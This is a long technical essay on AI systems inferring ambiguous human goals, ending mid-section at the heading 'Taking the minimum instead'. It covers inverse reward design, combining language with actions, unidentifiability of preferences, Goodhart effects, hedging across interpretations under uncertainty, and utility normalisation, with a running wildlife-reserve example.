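$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

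A stricter version, which finds the worst weights separately for each step of the route, worked better in their tests. They suggest this is because the sample needs only one set of weights that is pessimistic about lava and another that is pessimistic about grass, whereas the first version needs a single set that is pessimistic about everything.

A worst case also depends on the zero point chosen for each set of weights, even though moving that point doesn't change Alice's possible preferences. Suppose route A is worth 10 under one set of weights and 4 under another, while route B is worth 3 and 5. The worst cases are 4 for A and 3 for B, so the robot takes A. If we instead score both routes relative to B, then B is worth 0 under each set and A is worth 7 and −1, so the robot takes B.

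The planner's designer therefore has to choose a reference point, which determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. A robot that compares everything with its starting position will tend to stay put, while one that compares everything with its typical behaviour in training will try to keep behaving that way. Using training behaviour as the reference point worked best in Lavaland, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

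The planner avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took up that suggestion in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice wants a program to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the program never picks a bad one in her tests. The new method has her choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight ticket and one that would buy an $8 daytime ticket. Her choice reveals the missing preference. The original method could not have found it, because it only learns which behaviour is best in the tests. In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better results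 than the original method after about five answers. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning.

### Combining words with actions

People often rely on their actions to make their words clear. "Can you hold that door?" usually refers to the door the speaker is walking towards. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that uses both kinds of evidence. It works as follows:

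1. It lists every possible goal and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it plans how the person and the assistant could best reach it together.
3. It calculates how likely the person's actual moves would be under each plan, assuming that people usually choose efficient moves but sometimes make mistakes.
4. It picks a few important actions from each plan and writes them as simple commands. A language model then estimates how likely a person with those commands in mind would be to use the words the speaker used.
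5. It multiplies these likelihoods by the prior for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 1.
6. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

The assistant must not count its own moves as evidence of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the goal needed no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player tries to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors. Keys open doors of the same colour, and the player gives the assistant a single instruction. The researchers also showed puzzles to 100 people, who judged which gem the player wanted and how the assistant should help.

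| Method | Probability on the true gem | Correlation with people's judgements of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

A blind guess would give the true gem a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed little. They were much more useful combined with the words. For example, a player might ask for "the red key" when there are three, and only the player's route shows which one would help. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could read images, did barely better than guessing. The researchers suggest it had trouble with the spatial planning these puzzles require. In a second test with 25 household tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

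CLIPS can also help when the player's goal is unclear. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one. This helps whichever of those gems the player wants and has almost no downside.

These conditions were favourable because the true goal was always on the list and CLIPS already had the rules of the game. CLIPS also can't ask questions, and listing every goal becomes impossible as the number of goals grows.

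### Letting language models list and weigh the readings

According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), such Bayesian methods have a general weakness because they depend on goals specified by hand, and people can ask for almost anything in ordinary language. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to supply the list of possible goals.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used a small language model to turn a description of a scene into a formal model, including the goals a person in the scene might have. A separate program then did the Bayesian calculation. One task was to judge which food truck a student wanted from the student's path across a campus. The system's judgements had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.45 for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. On some other tasks o3 did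 as well or slightly better. When the small language model used the same formal model but weighed the possible goals itself, the correlation fell to 0.19, which suggests that it could set up the problem but was bad at the probabilities. More recent models may be better at both.

Other systems use a language model to weigh the possible meanings as well. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what the person did. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes a robot whose language model keeps a running record of what is confirmed, suspected and ruled out. Saparina and Lapata trained models to list interpretations, rewarding them for covering every valid answer to an ambiguous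 request and for not inventing extra readings of a clear one.

A list of goals may also have to change during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", then settles on a vanilla cake for 12 and later adds that it must be dairy-free. The paper's method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose new goals, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest by comparing them in pairs. The agent then acts on the highest-ranked goals.

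Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared GOOD with their own method, BALI, in 967 simulated cooking sessions. BALI also watches what the cook does, and it scores each possible action by how well it fits all the plausible recipes. When BALI asked no questions, its best guess was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for GOOD. But GOOD made 13.4 mistakes per session and BALI made 4.9. GOOD acted here on its single most likely recipe, so part of BALI's advantage may come from choosing actions that suit several recipes. However, BALI also plans a few steps ahead, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

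### Why behaviour can't settle the question alone

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into behaviour. CLIPS, for example, assumes that people mostly act efficiently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observation can establish such an assumption.

One approach describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, a pair fits the evidence when $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can pass this test, because some planner always produces $\pi$ from it.

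Suppose the warden never treats lame antelope. The warden may want the animals left wild. Or the warden may want every antelope to live, but be too disorganised to call the vet or wrongly believe that lame antelope always recover. These explanations combine different goals and planners but predict the same behaviour.

Scientists faced with several theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. In another, the person's only wish at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. Every sensible pair also has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which the person wants the opposite and always plans badly. So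 a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a competent warden who wants the animals to live from a hopelessly incompetent one who wants them dead.

These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible account of a person has to include many facts about human error. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

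People nonetheless judge each other's goals constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI needs similar assumptions. Asking the warden doesn't remove this need, because an answer is also behaviour. The AI has to assume that people's answers mostly reflect what they want, which is reasonable but can't be derived from the answers themselves.

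Subtle errors are a greater practical danger than the absurd pairs, which no engineer would build a system to take seriously. Many methods assume that people's mistakes are random, so they interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. If the warden forgets the same remote waterhole every week, such a system may infer that the warden wants the animals there to go thirsty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which wrong assumptions of this kind a method can tolerate. It concludes that nobody will ever remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

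Language models may have learned many of the shared assumptions from human writing. CLIPS closely matched human judges, which shows that a program can use enough of these assumptions to solve simple puzzles. This result is weaker evidence about real people, whose biases are much messier than those of a player looking for a gem.

### When the right reading isn't on the list

Bayes' rule only moves probability between the interpretations the AI is considering. An interpretation it leaves out effectively has a prior of 0, and no evidence can make it more probable. Researchers use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the true interpretation is among those being considered.

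Suppose the warden wants to stop disease spreading from the reserve to the cattle next door, a goal that none of the three readings covers. That goal fits the vet's arrival well. Workers then start building a fence. The system estimates the chance of a fence at 0.4 if the goal is survival, since it would keep out poachers, and at 0.1 under each of the other two readings. Its probabilities move from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The system is now fairly sure that the goal is survival, even though the fence is being built to keep disease from reaching the cattle.

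The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability the system gave to an observation before making it, which was 0.60 for the vet but only 0.25 for the fence. A run of low values suggests that the list is missing something. However, unlikely events also happen when the list is complete, and a low value doesn't show what to add. The system could reserve some probability for "something else", but it couldn't calculate how likely a fence would be if the warden wanted something else, or which actions would help.

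An outsider may have to supply the missing idea. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a program that grows barley and has no concept of fungus. After a bad harvest, a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The program then has to add the fungus, the use of fungicide and their effects on the harvest to its model. In simulations, the agent learned to make the best decisions even though it started out unaware of factors that mattered. But its adviser understood the whole problem and always gave honest, relevant advice, which a warden who hasn't thought the goal through can't do.

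Language models can suggest readings that no programmer thought of, though they may still miss the right one. Ma and colleagues tested this with 30 multiple-choice questions, using the possible answers as stand-ins for goals. When the candidates were certain to include the right answer, their pairwise ranking found it every time. When a language model generated the candidates, accuracy fell to 33%. Models asked for the answer directly scored about the same, 37%, so accuracy was probably limited by what the models knew. Results from small models on quiz questions may also be a poor guide to how well a strong model can guess what a warden wants.

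The cooking experiment is closer to a real task. Without asking questions, BALI made 4.9 mistakes per session when it had to generate the recipes itself, and 1.9 when Ghose and colleagues gave it the full list of 30.

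## When is it worth serving several interpretations at once?

Removing the poachers' snares is right under all three readings of the warden's sentence, so the system can do that without knowing which one the warden meant. It is harder to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a system divide the money between goals, because under the averaging rule, which picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value, a system can be almost completely undecided between two goals and still spend everything on one of them.

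### The robot that goes left forever

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of squares. Each turn it can stay put or move one square left or right. One candidate objective gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right square. The middle square earns nothing. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first objective and 49.9% to the second, and it cannot learn more. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 points on average and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there forever.

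This looks unfair, since a gap of 0.2 percentage points decides which objective gets every turn. Armstrong defends it by asking what a person who cared only about the right square would have agreed to before knowing which objective would be the favourite. If both are equally likely to be the favourite, always serving the favourite gives this person an even chance of getting every turn, which is half the turns on average. A robot that shuttled from end to end would spend half its time on the middle square, so each side would get only a quarter of the turns. Longer stays at each end would waste fewer turns, but an equal division can never give either side more than half. A supporter of either objective should therefore accept the policy in advance, although one of them will regret it later.

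The defence fails if the system tends to rate the intended objective as less probable than the alternative. Armstrong thinks this is common, because what people want is usually more complicated than the available substitutes, and many learning methods favour simple answers. On the reserve, "keep as many alive as possible" is easy to turn into a count, while "keep their suffering low" is not. A system that favours short descriptions would assign too much probability to the survival objective, and a warden who cared about suffering would have no reason to accept its bet.

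Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues more generally that an objective's probability sets the rate at which the system will trade it off against the others, rather than the share of resources it receives. An objective with a probability below one half isn't guaranteed any consideration, because some plan might suit the others so well that the gain outweighs a complete loss on this one. Armstrong replied in the comments that this is true only if value rises roughly in proportion to resources.

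### Diminishing returns

The reserve example shows how much that condition matters. Suppose the system can spend money on feed to help the animals survive, on fertility control to reduce suffering, and on removing old fences to make the reserve wilder. Assume for now that these measures don't interfere with each other, and that money spent on one interpretation achieves nothing if the warden meant another.

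If value is proportional to spending, each unit spent on survival adds 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.3 for low suffering and 0.2 for wildness. The whole budget should therefore go to survival, for an average of 50 points. Splitting it 50, 30 and 20 to match the probabilities gives an average of only 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 38.

Real spending seldom works like this. The first bales of feed save the hungriest antelope, and later ones fatten animals that would have lived anyway. A simple way to represent this is to make value equal to the square root of spending, so that it takes four times the money to do twice the good. The system then has to maximise

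$$0.5\sqrt{x_1} + 0.3\sqrt{x_2} + 0.2\sqrt{x_3}, \qquad x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 100$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the amounts for survival, low suffering and wildness. At the best split, moving a little money from one reading to another gains nothing, so an extra unit must add the same amount everywhere. An extra unit for reading $i$ adds about $p_i / (2\sqrt{x_i})$. These are equal when $\sqrt{x_i}$ is proportional to $p_i$, which makes the spending on each reading proportional to the *square* of its probability. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and they add up to 0.38. Survival therefore gets 65.8 units, low suffering 23.7 and wildness 10.5.

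The average value of this split is $\sqrt{100 \times 0.38} \approx 6.16$. Spending everything on survival gives 5, an equal three-way split gives 5.77, and dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities gives 6.07. Whether to split the money therefore matters much more than the exact shares.

The result is more sensitive to how quickly returns diminish. If value grows as $x^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, spending is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1-a)}$. With $a = 0.9$, the curve is only slightly bent, and survival gets 99.4 of the 100 units. If value grows as the logarithm of spending, which is more strongly curved than the square root, the shares match the probabilities exactly. So a system that misjudges the curve can hedge far too much or far too little, and it is hard to see how it would learn the rate at which the value of wildness levels off. Comments on Armstrong's post raise the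 same difficulty.

Armstrong also gives his robot diminishing returns. Once it has spent $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there is worth $1/(\log n + 1)$ points instead of 1. If the robot values later turns slightly less than earlier ones, it will keep returning to both squares forever, whatever their probabilities, as long as neither is zero. At nearly even odds it soon switches squares, but the wait can be extremely long. If it is 99% sure of the left square, a first turn on the right becomes the better choice only when $\log n + 1$ reaches 99, after about $4 \times 10^{42}$ turns.

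He argues that people fear one-sided outcomes because they know their values have diminishing returns, and simple objectives leave this out. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. An earlier post of his, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), tests what happens when the system has this information. It has 1,000 units to spend, again with square-root returns. It is told five things that people care about, and that they also care about 100 of another 1,000 things, but not which 100. If it ignores the second group, it spends 200 units on each of the five. If it averages over the possibilities, each of the 1,000 has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so by the rule of squares each gets a hundredth as much as a known one. Together, the 1,000 get two thirds of the budget. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) extends this approach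 to things that might be necessary or disastrous, which makes the average considerably more cautious.

Returns also diminish when a system gets several attempts. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training a language model on an average of several reward functions does not encourage varied answers, because some single answer always scores at least as well as any mix. In their method, the model writes several answers and each reward function counts only the best one, so a second answer that suits the same interpretation adds nothing.

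For cases where each reading has exactly one right answer, they calculate how often the system should give each answer. Suppose it drafts two plans for the warden, choosing the reading for each draft independently and at random. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it should choose survival 61% of the time, low suffering 35% and wildness 3%. With three drafts, the figures are 48%, 33% and 18%. After the news about the vet changed the probabilities to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, a system with two drafts should never choose wildness.

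Random choice is a poor way to hedge if the system can coordinate its drafts. Writing one draft for survival and one for low suffering would include the intended reading 80% of the time. The best random method would include it only 61% of the time, because it sometimes produces two drafts for the same reading. Still, the random method helped in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with four reward functions that each preferred a different length of answer. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long, while their method covered all four ranges and was just as accurate.

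### Actions that serve more than one reading

Even without diminishing returns, a system can have a reason to hedge if some action does well under several readings. Armstrong adds two compromise squares to the robot's world. One is worth 0.7 points under the left-hand objective and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other is worth the reverse. The first has an average value of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60, compared with 0.501 at the far left, so the robot goes to that compromise square and stays. It would keep preferring this square until it was more than 62.5% sure of the left-hand objective.

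In another variant, the objectives conflict, and each new square is worth 1.5 points under one objective and −0.1 under the other. The robot goes to the square that favours the left-hand objective. This averages about 0.70 across the two objectives but scores slightly worse than doing nothing under the right-hand one. A supporter of the right-hand objective would still have accepted this in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is worth 0.7 on average.

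The loss in Armstrong's example is small, but the averaging rule would allow a larger one. At these odds, the robot would still choose that square if doing so lowered the score on the right-hand objective by up to about 0.5 points a turn. If the right-hand objective had a probability of only 1%, the robot would accept a loss of nearly 50 points a turn, which would be especially worrying if the points stood for severe suffering.

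These cases differ in the shape of the trade-off between the two objectives. A graph can show how well each possible plan does under each objective. Its outer edge, called the Pareto boundary, is made up of the plans that can't do better under one objective without doing worse under the other.

- If the boundary bulges outwards, as it does with the 0.7 and 0.5 squares, there are compromises that beat a gamble between the extremes. On a smoothly rounded boundary, a small error in the probabilities leads to a slightly different compromise.
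- If the boundary is a straight line, as for the original robot, no compromise beats the better extreme. A small error in the probabilities can send the system from one end to the other.
- If the boundary bends inwards, compromises do worse than a gamble between the extremes, and the averaging rule never picks them, whatever the probabilities.

The same problem arises with physical robots. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, built a robot arm that helps a person who is steering it with a joystick, for example to pick up one of several bites of food. Older systems predict the goal before they help. In the feeding test, such a system helped only 31% of the time, because it took an average of 29 seconds to predict the goal with enough confidence. The new system chooses the movement that is best on average across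 the possible goals, given how likely each one is, so it turns the fork and moves towards the plate straight away. If two goals both lie ahead, moving forward helps with either. If the hand is exactly between them, no movement helps with both, and the system has to wait until the person's steering favours one.

In a simpler test, ten people picked up objects faster and steered less when they used the new system. But they felt less in control, and one complained that the system seemed to have "a mind of its own". They tended to prefer the older system, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. In the harder feeding task, people preferred the new system.

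It is unclear how often a good compromise exists for a more powerful system. Demski notes that the plausible readings of what someone wants should overlap a good deal, since they all have to fit the same evidence. But they overlap most on familiar plans. A system that searches widely for the plan with the highest average score across readings may settle on an unfamiliar one that is extremely good under some readings and terrible under another. If so, the overlap that makes hedging promising for an ordinary assistant would help less with a system that has many more options.

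### Charging for each reading

So far, serving another reading has had no fixed cost. In the square-root model, every reading therefore gets some money, however improbable it is, because the first fraction of a unit does so much good. A more realistic model includes a maintenance cost, which the system must pay for each reading it serves before the rest of the money spent on that reading does any good. For example, a vet draws the same salary whether there are two lame antelope or twenty.

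Call this cost $F$. A system that serves $k$ readings has $100 - kF$ units left to spend, and it should divide them in proportion to the squared probabilities, as before. The average value is then

$$\sqrt{(100 - kF)\,S_k}$$

where $S_k$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the readings it serves. The system should always serve the most probable ones, since they have the largest squares. $S_k$ is therefore 0.25 for survival alone, 0.34 with low suffering added and 0.38 with all three.

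Serving the third reading is worthwhile if it gives a larger number under the square root:

$$0.38\,(100 - 3F) > 0.34\,(100 - 2F)$$

This simplifies to $38 - 1.14F > 34 - 0.68F$, and then to $4 > 0.46F$. The system should drop "leave them wild" when $F$ exceeds about 8.7 units. The same comparison for the second reading is

$$0.34\,(100 - 2F) > 0.25\,(100 - F)$$

which simplifies to $9 > 0.43F$. The system should drop "keep their suffering low" as well when $F$ exceeds about 20.9, and then spend everything on survival.

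| Cost per reading | Value with one reading | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.83 | **6.16** |
| 5 | 4.87 | 5.53 | **5.68** |
| 10 | 4.74 | **5.22** | 5.16 |
| 25 | **4.33** | 4.12 | 3.08 |

More generally, if the budget is $B$ and the system already serves $k$ readings, it should add one with probability $p$ when

$$F < \frac{B\,p^2}{S_k + (k+1)\,p^2}$$

The threshold grows with the budget, so a system with a larger budget can serve less likely readings. With 1,000 units, the reserve system would serve all three readings until the cost per reading reached 87. The threshold also falls quickly as a reading becomes less probable. After the news about the vet, the system should drop wildness once the cost exceeds about half a unit, but should serve low suffering up to a cost of almost 31.

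When many readings are equally likely, the best number to serve is $B/2F$, as long as there are at least that many. Oddly, this means the system should use half of its budget on maintenance. If the budget $B$ is 100 units and maintaining each reading takes $F = 5$ units, the system would serve ten readings and have only 50 units left to act on them.

Dropping an interpretation in this sense means doing no work on it for now. The system keeps it on the list and can return to it if the evidence changes. Remembering an interpretation usually takes much less work than acting on it.

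### What the cost consists of

In the reserve model, $F$ is a sum of money, but serving several goals may also require a system to give up tools that only work for a single goal. In another test, Javdani and colleagues had a robot and a person work on the same set of gift boxes. The robot that served several goals at once got in the person's way less, but it didn't reliably finish sooner, because the older type of robot could use faster planning software once it had settled on a goal.

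Serving several interpretations also takes more computation. A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 model doubted that any system could keep track of as many variables as people care about. For language models, at least, each additional guess can require little extra computation. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) trained 16 versions of a model together, each of which amounts to a different guess at the reward function. The versions shared nearly all of their network and differed only in small modules at the end. Together they took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than a single model, whereas 16 separate copies would need about 16 times the memory and computation. However, all of these guesses came from the same training data with different random weightings. Such small modules might not be able to represent interpretations as far apart as survival and wildness.

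Other ways to save computation give up some of the hedging. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes methods that keep several reward models but use only one for each input, so each decision rests on a single model. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) jointly train a group of models that judge answers, then merge them into one that takes no more computation to run than any other single model. After the merger, the members' weights can no longer be changed in response to new evidence.

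Sometimes a design that serves two aims is bad at both. One example, from a discussion under Demski's post, is an AI that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It has no reason to make half of each. It might instead invent a "stapleclip" that counts as both, but this might have to be larger than either. We can work out how much larger it could be and still be worth making. If a stapleclip takes $s$ times as much metal, the AI can make $1/s$ as many, and all of them count whichever goal is right. If it makes only paperclips, there is an even chance that none of them count. Stapleclips are worth making if $s$ is less than 2. A dual-purpose design is harder to justify when one goal is much more likely than the other. If the AI is 90% sure that the goal is paperclips, $s$ has to be less than about 1.1.

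A system whose parts favour different interpretations may also undo its own work. Suppose an AI's goal is to make water, and it discovers that hydrogen has a common light form and a rare heavy one, both of which form water. On reflection, it might conclude that only one kind counts. But if part of the AI favours light water and another part favours heavy water, each may keep converting the other's output, using a lot of resources. A fixed split, such as 90% heavy and 10% light, would leave more of both.

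Feed and fertility control on the reserve could conflict in a similar way. Suppose each unit spent on one cancels a fraction $c$ of a unit spent on the other, but can't make the result worse than spending nothing. If the system divides 100 units between them, only $100(1-c)$ have an effect, and the best split is worth $\sqrt{34(1-c)}$. Spending everything on feed is worth $\sqrt{25}$, or 5. Hedging is therefore better only if $c$ is below about 0.26.

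Averaging measures that cancel completely can leave a system with no basis for choosing an answer. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model with two exactly opposite reward functions, one of which rewarded odd numbers whenever the other rewarded even ones. The average reward was zero for every answer, so ordinary training taught the model nothing. Their method taught it to produce both odd and even numbers, which works when someone can pick from several answers but not when the system has to take a single action.

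### Readings that are easy to satisfy

The split of 66, 24 and 11 assumes that a unit of money achieves as much under every reading. If taking down fences were so cheap that any amount spent on wildness scored three times as much as the same amount spent on survival, the probability of wildness would be tripled before squaring. The squares would then be 0.25, 0.09 and 0.36, and wildness would get 51 units even though it is the least likely reading. If value were also proportional to spending, wildness would get all 100, since 0.2 × 3 is more than 0.5.

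The opposite happens to a reading that is hard to satisfy. Some of the variables in Armstrong's 2018 model are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times the investment to reach the same level. The system spends a fortieth as much on a stiff variable as on an ordinary one with the same probability, and the stiff variable reaches only a fortieth of the level. Armstrong compares the general problem to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. With enough candidate objectives, some will be very easy to satisfy by chance, and most of the system's effort will go to those that are easy and not too improbable. If what people really want is complicated, the system may put very little effort into it.

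A high score can have two causes, which call for different responses. Wildness may really take few resources to provide, in which case it makes sense to devote more to it. Or the score may only reflect the units, since one reading might count antelope in the thousands while another rates suffering from 0 to 10. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong's account of work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, includes an extreme example from ethics. A theory that doubles the value of a world for each additional person produces numbers so large that it outweighs every rival, even if hardly anyone believes it.

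The usual remedy is to rescale the objectives before averaging them, so that each has the same range or spread. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives some of these methods an intuitive meaning. An objective's scale is the amount its supporter would pay to take control from an opponent who wanted the exact opposite. Dividing the objective by that amount sets the gap between its worst and best plans to 1, which is the min–max method.

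| Method | What it makes equal across objectives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max | The gap between the worst plan and the best | It depends on terrible plans that the system would never choose |
| Mean–max | The gap between a random plan and the best | It needs a definition of "random", and listing the same plan twice changes the result |
| Variance | The spread of scores across all plans | Duplicate plans and irrelevant details both change the result |
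| Equal value per dollar | The value of one more unit of money | It can give absurd results for an objective that money hardly affects |

The group found no method that was best in every way. Armstrong liked the idea behind mean–max best, but min–max had the best formal properties. He later conceded in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that the random plan in mean–max is a problem. The last method in the table comes from a comment on the original account.

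On the reserve, min–max rescaling would divide the wildness scores by three and restore the original split, with 10.5 units for wildness. That is right if the factor of three came from the choice of units, but if wildness really is easier to provide, rescaling removes a good reason to spend more on it. Rescaling also exaggerates small stakes. If the system can barely affect how wild the reserve is, min–max gives the tiny difference between its best and worst plans as much weight as the difference between a thriving herd and a dead one. The system can't tell from the scores alone which of these situations it is in. It would need to know how much the outcomes under each reading would matter to a warden who held it, for example how many units such a warden would give up to save one antelope or to take down one fence.

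## Should it average, guard against the worst case, or hold back?

The averaging rule can favor a plan that is terrible under one reading because it is good under another. Several other rules limit that risk, but each has a drawback. To compare them, suppose the system on the reserve has four plans to choose from and doesn't yet know which reading the warden meant. All four include removing the snares, and all except the last also use up the rest of the budget. All scores use the same scale, where 0 means leaving the reserve as it is.

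| Plan | Survival (0.5) | Low suffering (0.3) | Wildness (0.2) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed the animals in pens | 100 | 20 | −100 | 36 | −100 |
| Send out a vet team with feed | 50 | 45 | −20 | 34.5 | −20 |
| Take down the old fences | 25 | 20 | 40 | 26.5 | 20 |
| Save the rest of the budget | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The averaging rule picks the pens by a small margin, even though a warden who wanted the animals left wild would be appalled. The rule would keep picking the pens until their wildness score fell below −107.5.

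### Is a mixture of flawed objectives any safer?

Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging doesn't remove the danger of optimising a flawed objective, because a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives is itself slightly wrong. The mixture may be closer to the intended objective, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect the failure to be milder.

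Demski's warning about objectives with a probability below one half follows from arithmetic. Suppose plans score from 0 to 1 on every objective, and the intended objective has probability $p$. The best plan for the intended objective scores 1 on it, so its average score, weighted by probability, is at least $p$. The worst plan scores 0 on it but can still average up to $1-p$ if it scores 1 on all the others. If $p$ is below one half, the worst plan for the intended objective may therefore have the higher average.

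Armstrong replies that if people would suffer a steep loss when something important disappears, the objective should include that loss, and a system that maximizes the average will then avoid it. In the reserve example, a warden who regards penned animals as a complete failure might score the pens at −1,000 for wildness. The pens' average score then drops to −144, so the system sends out the vet team.

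The reply works if the designer knows which losses are steep and has included them. Demski's argument applies when the designer has missed a steep loss or badly underestimated one. Armstrong and Demski agree that the intended objective has to be among the candidates. Armstrong hopes to guarantee this by defining the objective as the result of a set procedure for working out people's preferences, while Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function to find.

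The *AISC team report*, by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp research programme, accepts part of each argument. If a system's probabilities capture everything anyone knows about the goal, including how its estimates tend to go wrong, no rule does better than averaging. But real systems have only approximate probabilities, so they maximise an approximation to the right average, and Goodhart's law applies to that approximation. The participants doubt that another layer of probabilities would help, since it would be approximate too.

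One of their examples gives each plan a score equal to its true value plus a random error, where some plans have much larger errors than others. A fairly high score is then good evidence for a plan. An extremely high score probably comes from a plan with large errors, so the plan's expected value falls back towards the average. A system that accounts for this will choose a plan with a fairly high score, whereas one that treats all the errors as about the same size will choose the plan with the highest score.

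According to the theory summarised in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation keeps helping if extremely good plans are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

Demski suggests that a system could correct its estimates from experience. If plans it scored above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it should score similar plans lower. This helps with ordinary noise, but the system has no record to draw on for plans unlike any it has tried. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that some forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear only under stronger optimisation, so a system can pass every early test and still fail later.

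### Goods, necessities and disasters

Armstrong shows how to include steep losses in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He sorts the things people might care about into three classes. Ordinary goods, $g$, are worth more the more there is of them, and people can trade one for another. Necessities, $n$, are things without which nothing else has value, such as the existence of conscious minds. Potential disasters, $d$, are things such as suffering that become extremely bad when they go below zero. If the system knew what belonged in each class, the utility function would be

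$$U = \Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)\prod_j H(n_j) \;-\; \sum_k e^{-d_k}$$

Here $H(n)$ is 1 if the necessity is at zero or above and 0 if it is below. A single missing necessity therefore reduces the value of all the ordinary goods to zero. The last term grows very quickly. A disaster variable at −1 subtracts about 2.7 points, while one at −10 subtracts about 22,000.

The system is uncertain which of these things matter, so it averages over the possibilities. If 5 of 50 possible necessities are real, each has a one-in-ten chance of being real, so losing one cuts the expected value of the ordinary goods by a tenth. If a possible disaster has only a 1% chance of mattering, letting it fall to −10 lowers the average by about 220 points. Averaging therefore makes the system quite cautious about disasters, even unlikely ones.

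This approach tolerates some errors. If the designer misjudges how many of the 50 necessities are real, the penalty changes in size but doesn't disappear. Putting something in the wrong class is more serious, because a system that treats a necessity as an ordinary good may trade it away. If the designer leaves something out, the system has no reason to protect it. The designer therefore needs a complete list and a good idea of how each thing on it behaves, but no longer needs exact weights.

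### Taking the minimum instead

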